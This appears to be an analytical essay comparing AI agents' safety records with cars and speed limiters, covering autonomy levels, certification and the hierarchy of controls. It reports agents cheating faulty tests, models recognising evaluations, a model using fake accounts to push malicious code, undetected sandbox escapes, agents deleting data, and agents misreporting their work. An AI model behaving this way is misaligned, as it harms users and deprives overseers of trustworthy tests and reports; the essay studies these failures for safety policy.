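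The tasks also have to be similar. An agent that has read a calendar correctly a thousand times has not been tested on sending invitations, so the count for each new permission starts near zero. Early failures have to do little damage, and someone has to notice them; otherwise no one learns anything from the early stages. The user must also be able to withdraw a permission before the agent does much damage.

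An agent's safety record can also become less informative overnight, because its maker can replace the model, whereas a surgeon is the same person from one day to the next. Some of the old record still counts, since a new version usually has much in common with the last, but a cautious user would supervise the new version more closely for a while.

### Same model, different company

A model's behaviour can change greatly even if nobody alters the model. In Vaid's experiments, almost every agent that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted went on to cheat too. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task honestly.

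When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Adding one sentence explaining that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 out of 68 to 30 out of 68. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected agents' later work in the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen one cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. A company that ran only solo tests would not have found any of these effects, however many tests it ran.

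Vaid used only programming problems, ran most of the experiments on a single OpenAI model, and usually planted the first cheat. Seeing an accepted cheat did not always lead an agent to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. Warnings from teammates could also reduce cheating. In one experiment where nothing in the record was labelled "accepted", 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, but only 12 did so when a teammate had posted a warning, and 2 when there were two warnings. In the large networks, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

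### When the model suspects a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the test would have kept producing excellent results, because the software would have recognised it each time.

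Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

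A model can consider that it may be in a test without concluding that it is, or acting differently as a result. In the worst case, though, the model would behave perfectly whenever the thought of a test occurred to it. Of 10,000 clean test runs, only the 400 in which it had no such thought would then be evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.75 percent instead of 0.03 percent, 25 times as high.

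Evaluators need to measure how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 on this point. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its automated audits, the model's internal signs of test awareness seemed to influence a concrete choice. According to cheema, the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

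Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had left internet access on, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

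Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, which makes it harder to dismiss the attack as play-acting. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

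A model's test record may understate its danger if it behaves better when it treats a situation as a test, or overstate it if the model misbehaves because it treats the situation as unreal. Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

Records of real use avoid part of this problem, but they include only the failures that somebody notices. The institute also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off workspace) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Excluding runs in which it refused, Mythos 5.2 escaped the least protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The institute had told the models to try, and it tested a version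 with its safeguards off, so these rates don't measure how often they escape in ordinary work. But if newer agents are better at avoiding notice, a log that shows no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than they had expected.

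### One model, a million tasks

Human drivers mostly fail one at a time, but copies of the same AI model share its weaknesses, so one faulty update or cleverly worded email can affect all of them at once.

A long clean record can prove almost nothing about safety when failures share a single cause. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a day and causes 300 serious losses a day on average. If the losses occur at random, the company will see some on the first day. But if they all come from one flaw that only a rare event triggers, about once a year, nothing goes wrong for months, and then about 110,000 customers suffer a loss on the same day.

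If 100 days pass without a loss, which would happen about three times in four, the company has a record of 100 million clean tasks. Using the rule of three, it would put the rate of loss below 3 in 100 million, when the true long-run average is 3 in 10,000. The estimate is wrong because it treats each task as a separate trial, when for this flaw each day is a single trial and the record covers only 100 days.

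Agents that communicate can also pass failures to one another. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which agents found a shared message board, after which bad behaviour seems to have spread through the group. The foundation cautions that the board may only have encouraged agents that were already looking for ways to cheat, since others were unlikely to find it.

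A company can reduce the danger by releasing updates gradually, using several different models, and testing rare conditions. Different models may still share training data and weaknesses, so using two doesn't necessarily double the protection.

### Harms too large to wait for

A technology can build up a safety record only if people can survive its failures. Regulators want a fault that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that from the record alone, a thousand aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 340 years without such a fault. Engineers therefore use other evidence. They test each part until it breaks, work out which combinations of faults would be fatal, and install backups that don't fail for the same reasons as the main system.

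With the most serious harms that people fear from AI, such as help with a biological weapon or a system that escapes human control, the first failure would be a catastrophe. The same may be true of an error by agents that control a power grid. In such cases, the safety record will be perfect until the day of the catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which scientists from many countries wrote for governments, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may impose rules that prove useless, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late.

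AI developers do not rely on records alone for these risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment (aims that conflict with what people want) is very unlikely in its models. Its reasons include experience with earlier models, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. The argument from experience would be weaker if a model's tendencies changed suddenly as models grew, or if awareness of being tested were more common than Anthropic believes, and the report lists both possibilities among the limits of its case.

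One objection is that this reasoning would rule out any new technology, since nothing new has a safety record and almost anyone can imagine a disaster. Someone in 1830 could have demanded proof that railways would never do terrible harm, and no engineer could have given it. Waiting also means more people die if the new technology is safer than the old one. Kalra herself made this point in 2017, when she and David Groves estimated that holding back self-driving cars until they were nearly perfect could lead to many avoidable deaths.

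The objection is right about most technologies, because most fail on a scale people can learn from. Early trains killed people in individual accidents, and engineers improved brakes and signals afterwards. People can also learn from the mistakes of an agent that files expenses. Demanding evidence in advance is reasonable only when someone can describe how a failure would happen, and that failure would be too large to recover from and too fast or widespread to stop.

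A technology can sometimes be shown to be safe before it has a safety record. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and denser stars with at least as much energy for billions of years without destroying them. There is no comparable natural evidence for AI agents, so putting one in charge of a power grid would require another kind of evidence, such as proof that operators can disconnect it in time and run the grid without it.

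## Should the limit be on the machine, the user or the surroundings?

A golf cart that can't go faster than 15 miles per hour doesn't need a test at 115. Its ordinary use covers every speed it can reach, so counting accidents is enough to show how dangerous golf carts are. The same holds for an email agent that can write drafts but can't send them. If a thousand companies use it for a year, their experience is a fair test. The agent may still fail that test, because a reader can miss a serious mistake in a draft.

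The core-promise argument doesn't apply to machines like these, because they have no faster or freer use that the record could leave out. Most cars and agents do have such a use, but a limit can make them more like these machines. Lawmakers and engineers have tried putting the limit on the car, on the driver and on the road.

### How a speed limiter works

The simplest limiter caps a vehicle's top speed, and many trucking fleets already use one. It can stop a car from doing 115 on a motorway but not 60 in a village. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) adjusts to the speed limit on each road. A camera reads the signs, or a satellite receiver finds the car on a digital map of speed limits. A computer compares the limit with the car's speed and warns the driver, makes the accelerator harder to press or cuts engine power. ISA does not use the brakes, according to BGR's *Multiple US States Are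 Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices*, so a car could still pick up speed downhill.

Every new car sold in the EU has had to include ISA since July 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires that drivers be able to switch the system off, and to exceed the limit while it is on. It comes back on each time they start the car. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical details, allows carmakers to comply with a warning alone. Some cars cut engine power at the limit, but the driver can override this by pressing the pedal harder, as ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* explains. A European car with ISA can therefore still reach 115. The rule has changed the default setting, and data on its effects will show how people drive with a reminder.

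Even a bill that required only a warning failed in California. In 2024 the state legislature voted to require new cars, from the 2030 models on, to alert drivers going 10 miles per hour over the limit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because federal law already covers vehicle safety and a state rule would create a patchwork of regulations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom vetoes bill that would have required speed-limit alert systems* (2024). The trial judge in *Schemel* had wanted a single national standard for much the same reason. Republican opponents of the bill said that it would restrict people's freedom and that the alerts could distract drivers.

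### Limiters for people who have already sped

American states have since aimed at drivers with bad records, and their devices are much harder to override.

| Where | Who has to have a device | From | Who can see its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Anyone who buys a new car | July 2024 | Authorities, as totals only |
| Virginia | Reckless drivers and street racers, if a court orders it | July 2026 | The state, within 24 hours |
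| New York City | Owners of cars with 16 school-zone speeding violations in 12 months | When the city sets up its pilot | Courts, to check that the device is in place and working |
| Washington State | Drivers with certain convictions or repeated violations | January 2029 | The device company, unless a court orders otherwise |

Accounts conflict on whether Virginia judges must order a speed limiter for anyone convicted of driving above 100 miles per hour. Boleman (2026), in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*, writes that they must, but Governing's *Vehicle Speed-Limiting Technology Gets a Foothold in State Law* reports that the governor removed such a requirement before signing the law. According to Virginia DMV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*, drivers with too many penalty points can also choose to drive with a limiter for nine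 months instead of losing their licence for 90 days. Anyone who chooses the limiter evidently wants a car for more than its ability to break the speed limit, so the number who choose it would be useful evidence about the core-promise argument's first premise.

New York's legislators narrowed their law before passing it. The original bill covered drivers with six speed or red-light tickets in a year, about 150,000 people. The version they passed covers drivers with 16 speeding violations, fewer than 18,000 people, according to Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul’s ‘Stop Super Speeders’ Proposal* (2026). One police officer had 547 speed-camera and red-light violations since 2022. The device stays in the car for a year after a first offence and indefinitely after a fourth.

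The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025) lets a driver override the limiter three times in a calendar month and keeps the driver "exclusively responsible" for driving safely. Carmakers have no duty to fit the devices and are generally not liable for them, which may help explain why their trade association, Auto Innovators, praised the bill.

### What the trials measured

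New York City tested ISA in 500 of its own vehicles. Time spent driving well over the limit fell by 64 percent, according to *As States Consider New Legislation, Guide Shares Steps to Advance High-Tech Solution* (2026), published by GHSA, an association of state road safety offices. *New York mandates ISA for “super-speeders”*, published by Global NCAP, which campaigns for ISA, instead reports a 64 percent fall in speeding *incidents* compared with control groups. The two measures differ because one long stretch of speeding can last longer than ten short bursts. The effect is large on either measure, but these drivers were city employees in city vehicles, and someone with 16 violations may try harder to get around the device.

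In Washington, D.C., school buses with speed limiters covered 10,000 miles without speeding. This suggests that the devices worked, but measuring how much difference they made would require knowing how often the buses sped before. The distance is also too short to measure any effect on deaths, since Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each traffic death.

GHSA also says that ISA could prevent up to 22,000 fatal crashes a year. That is hard to believe, because GHSA attributes just over 11,000 deaths in 2024 to speeding. A device that only enforces the speed limit should not prevent twice as many fatal crashes as speeding causes, unless most speeding crashes are missing from the official count. BGR reports a more modest forecast, that the EU's rules will cut road deaths by 20 percent.

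The objection about liberty is weaker for offenders than it was for every Californian buying a car, because the usual alternative is losing the right to drive. Cost is a fair complaint, since a device and its installation can come to $1,500, though most schemes rent them out and New York will give them free to some people on low incomes. Critics also worry that a driver may suddenly need to accelerate. Overrides allow this, but they also work for a driver who is merely impatient. The device can also misidentify the road. A Polish report, Interia's *GPS pomylił drogę i auto nie chciało przyspieszyć. Nowa kara dla piratów*, describes a speed-limited car in the United States that would not accelerate because of a GPS error.

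### Drivers and roads

States traditionally put the limit on the driver, through licences, fines and suspensions. But Washington's legislature found that more than 70 percent of people with suspended licences keep driving. In 2025 a driver with a suspended licence killed a mother and two of her children in Brooklyn while reportedly going more than twice the speed limit. The driver had nearly 100 traffic violations from the previous two years, including 18 for speeding in a school zone. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance in Washington* (2026) points out that richer drivers can pay their fines, while poorer drivers can lose their licences over the debt.

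The 70 percent figure shows why legislators want the car to enforce the limit, though it doesn't prove that suspensions are useless, because people who keep driving while suspended may drive less. A limiter only partly solves the problem, since a person who ignores a suspension might also borrow a car without one. Streetsblog NYC notes that it is unclear whether a police officer who stops such a driver would know about the order.

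A speed hump slows a driver with a suspended licence as much as anyone else. A barrier between opposing lanes can keep a drifting car from hitting a lorry head-on without slowing anyone. Changes to the road also help prevent deaths that no speed limiter would. According to Governing, most road deaths happen in crashes where nobody was over the limit. Legislators can lower the limit on a dangerous road, and engineers can rebuild the road so that people drive more slowly or cross each other's paths less often.

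### Limits built into agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which names the user's role at each level, illustrates all five with one request. A user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. The model, the tools and the computer are the same throughout:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user opens a search engine and the agent suggests queries.
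- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, and the two divide the work.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent does the work and asks which literature to explore. The user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent asks only for things like passwords and for a yes or no on the report's format.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent writes the whole report without asking the user anything.

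This means developers can limit an agent's autonomy without using a weaker model, much as a governor would have limited the Impala's speed without a weaker engine. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think the risks of level 5 autonomy outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow an exception for an agent in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world.

They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level. The outside body would run private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a certificate stating the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer who later connected the agent to a database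 would have to apply again, although a small change might get a quicker review.

A certificate of this kind would make an agent's record a fairer test, since its users could no longer drift from level 2 to level 5 unnoticed. But levels 4 and 5 may differ little in practice. According to the essay, if a simple approval is all that stops a level 4 agent, its risk is similar to that of a level 5 agent. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of requests, so a level 4 certificate could describe a control that rarely stops the agent.

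Some US legislators would put a limit on the model itself, before anyone can use it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It was still a proposal in early December 2026. When the first failure could be a catastrophe, the main attraction of such a rule is that regulators don't have to wait for a record of use. The idea isn't unusual, since the EU already requires carmakers to get approval for new vehicles before selling them.

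However, European approval doesn't stop a car from going far above the speed limit, and approval of a model would leave a similar gap because customers choose an agent's tools and permissions after the model is released. The approving body would have to test the model in the least restricted setups customers are likely to use, or limit which setups its approval covers. It would also have to rely on tests that the model might recognise as tests.

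### The people who deploy agents

A licence for people who run agents would be the nearest equivalent to a driving licence. It should probably test knowledge of the work itself, such as law for someone setting up a legal agent, because in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, practice with agents did not help people catch hidden faults. The EU's AI Act similarly requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

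Taking a licence away might sometimes work better for users of AI agents than it does for drivers. A suspended driver can keep using a car, but a company that runs agents on its own servers can close a customer's account, and the customer can then no longer use them. But a person can run free software such as OpenClaw with a freely available model on their own computer, and nobody can switch that off from outside.

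In research on human error, the person approach attributes a failure to an individual and responds with training or penalties. The system approach assumes that individuals will make mistakes and changes their surroundings so that the mistakes do less harm. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) applies both approaches to AI agents. It treats the agent as the fallible individual, so training the model is the person approach. It argues that developers should also work on the connections between the agent and everything it can affect.

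Some of Bellay and colleagues' examples show why training may not be enough. A tool labelled "deliver pizza" could actually fire a cannon, and even a well-behaved agent would have no way to tell. An agent with too much text to process can lose its safety instructions, as happened when Summer Yue's agent began deleting her email. Their paper is a research proposal without experiments, so it doesn't show how much their remedies would help.

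### Changing what surrounds the agent

People often describe limits on AI as "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) questions whether that idea is too simple and turns to safety engineering for something more specific. One tool that safety engineers have long used in factories is the hierarchy of controls. It ranks ways to reduce a danger, starting with those that depend least on people behaving well. Applied to cars and to an email agent, it might look like this:

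| Control | Car | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Take the train | Don't connect the agent to the mailbox |
| Substitute something safer | Use a slower vehicle | Use an agent that can draft but not send |
| Engineer a barrier | Fit a limiter or build a median barrier | Hold every message for ten minutes before it leaves |
| Make a rule | Set speed limits and require licences | Tell staff to read every message to a client |
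| Protect against the damage | Wear a seat belt | Keep backups and buy insurance |

A "guardrail" could mean either the ten-minute hold or the instruction to staff, but the instruction may fail when everyone is busy, while the hold still works. The ranking isn't absolute, since seat belts come last yet account for more than half the lives that vehicle safety technology has saved in the United States. The measures in the first two rows also reduce usefulness the most.

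Isolated workspaces, accounts with few permissions and reversible actions all belong in the middle row. They have to be outside the agent's control to work. Google's Antigravity agent deleted files with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. A storage system that kept every deleted file for 30 days, whatever command the agent used, would have protected them. Similarly, if an agent can't get out of its workspace, its record is a fair test of what it can do to the outside world, but in the UK's tests Mythos 5.2 often escaped the weakest sandbox undetected.

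Lu and Bengio (2026) argue in *AI Safety* that failures often arise across several layers, so AI needs safer models, controls on tools and access, independent checks, monitoring, and governance. The data loss at PocketOS fits this pattern. The agent chose a destructive command, its access key allowed far more than it should have, and the same command could also destroy the backups. Fixing any one of these problems could have saved the data.

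The surroundings also include people who have never used an agent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means institutions can withstand a failure and recover from it. For example, if a company phones its suppliers before it accepts new bank details, a false invoice does little harm, whether a criminal, a careless employee or an agent sent it. The company doesn't need to know which models exist or how their owners have set them up. Resilience helps much less with failures that nobody can recover from.

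### What an agent's speedometer would measure

Limiting autonomy requires a way to measure it, and there is no agreed measure. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate is below a target, a person joins in, at first only approving or rejecting actions and then doing more in each round until the agent reaches the target. The least human involvement needed to reach the target determines the agent's autonomy level.

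The procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much freedom it takes. A poor agent that never asks for help and often breaks things would miss the target when working alone, so it could receive a low level even though it acts like a level 5 agent. The result also describes a test, like the top speed in a car's specifications, so it can't serve as a speedometer, which has to show what is happening now.

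One candidate is the number of irreversible actions that nobody has reviewed. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions overnight. It reads 380 messages and pages, makes 17 changes that its user can undo, and sends 3 emails. A dial showing 3 would help the user decide where to look first far more than a dial showing 400 would. But the user couldn't tell from it whether the emails confirmed a lunch or settled a lawsuit, so it would measure severity less well than a car's speed does.

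A driver can check the speedometer while driving, but a user who leaves an agent running overnight is asleep, so someone else may have to monitor it. The EU's rules for cars offer a model. Carmakers had to report how much of the time people drove with intelligent speed assistance switched off, and how much of the time they overrode it. Authorities passed the totals to the European Commission every six months for two years. AI developers could similarly report the share of agents' working time with approvals switched off, and how often users let a blocked action go ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some similar figures, but each company chose what to count.

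New European cars also carry a recorder that the driver can't switch off. It stores the car's speed and braking just before, during and after a crash, and authorities may use the data only for research, without identifying the car. A similar record of an agent's last few hundred actions before a serious loss would help investigators. An agent's record would be harder to keep private, because a log of an email agent's work can include the email. American states already disagree about data that reveals much less. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program* calls for devices that can send the driver's log to the state within a day, while Washington keeps such data from third parties unless a court orders its release.

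The software around the agent should keep the record, whoever reads it, because an agent's own account can be wrong. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that his data was permanently lost when it wasn't. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds after carrying out only the first and last of five steps, but reports that it has done all five.
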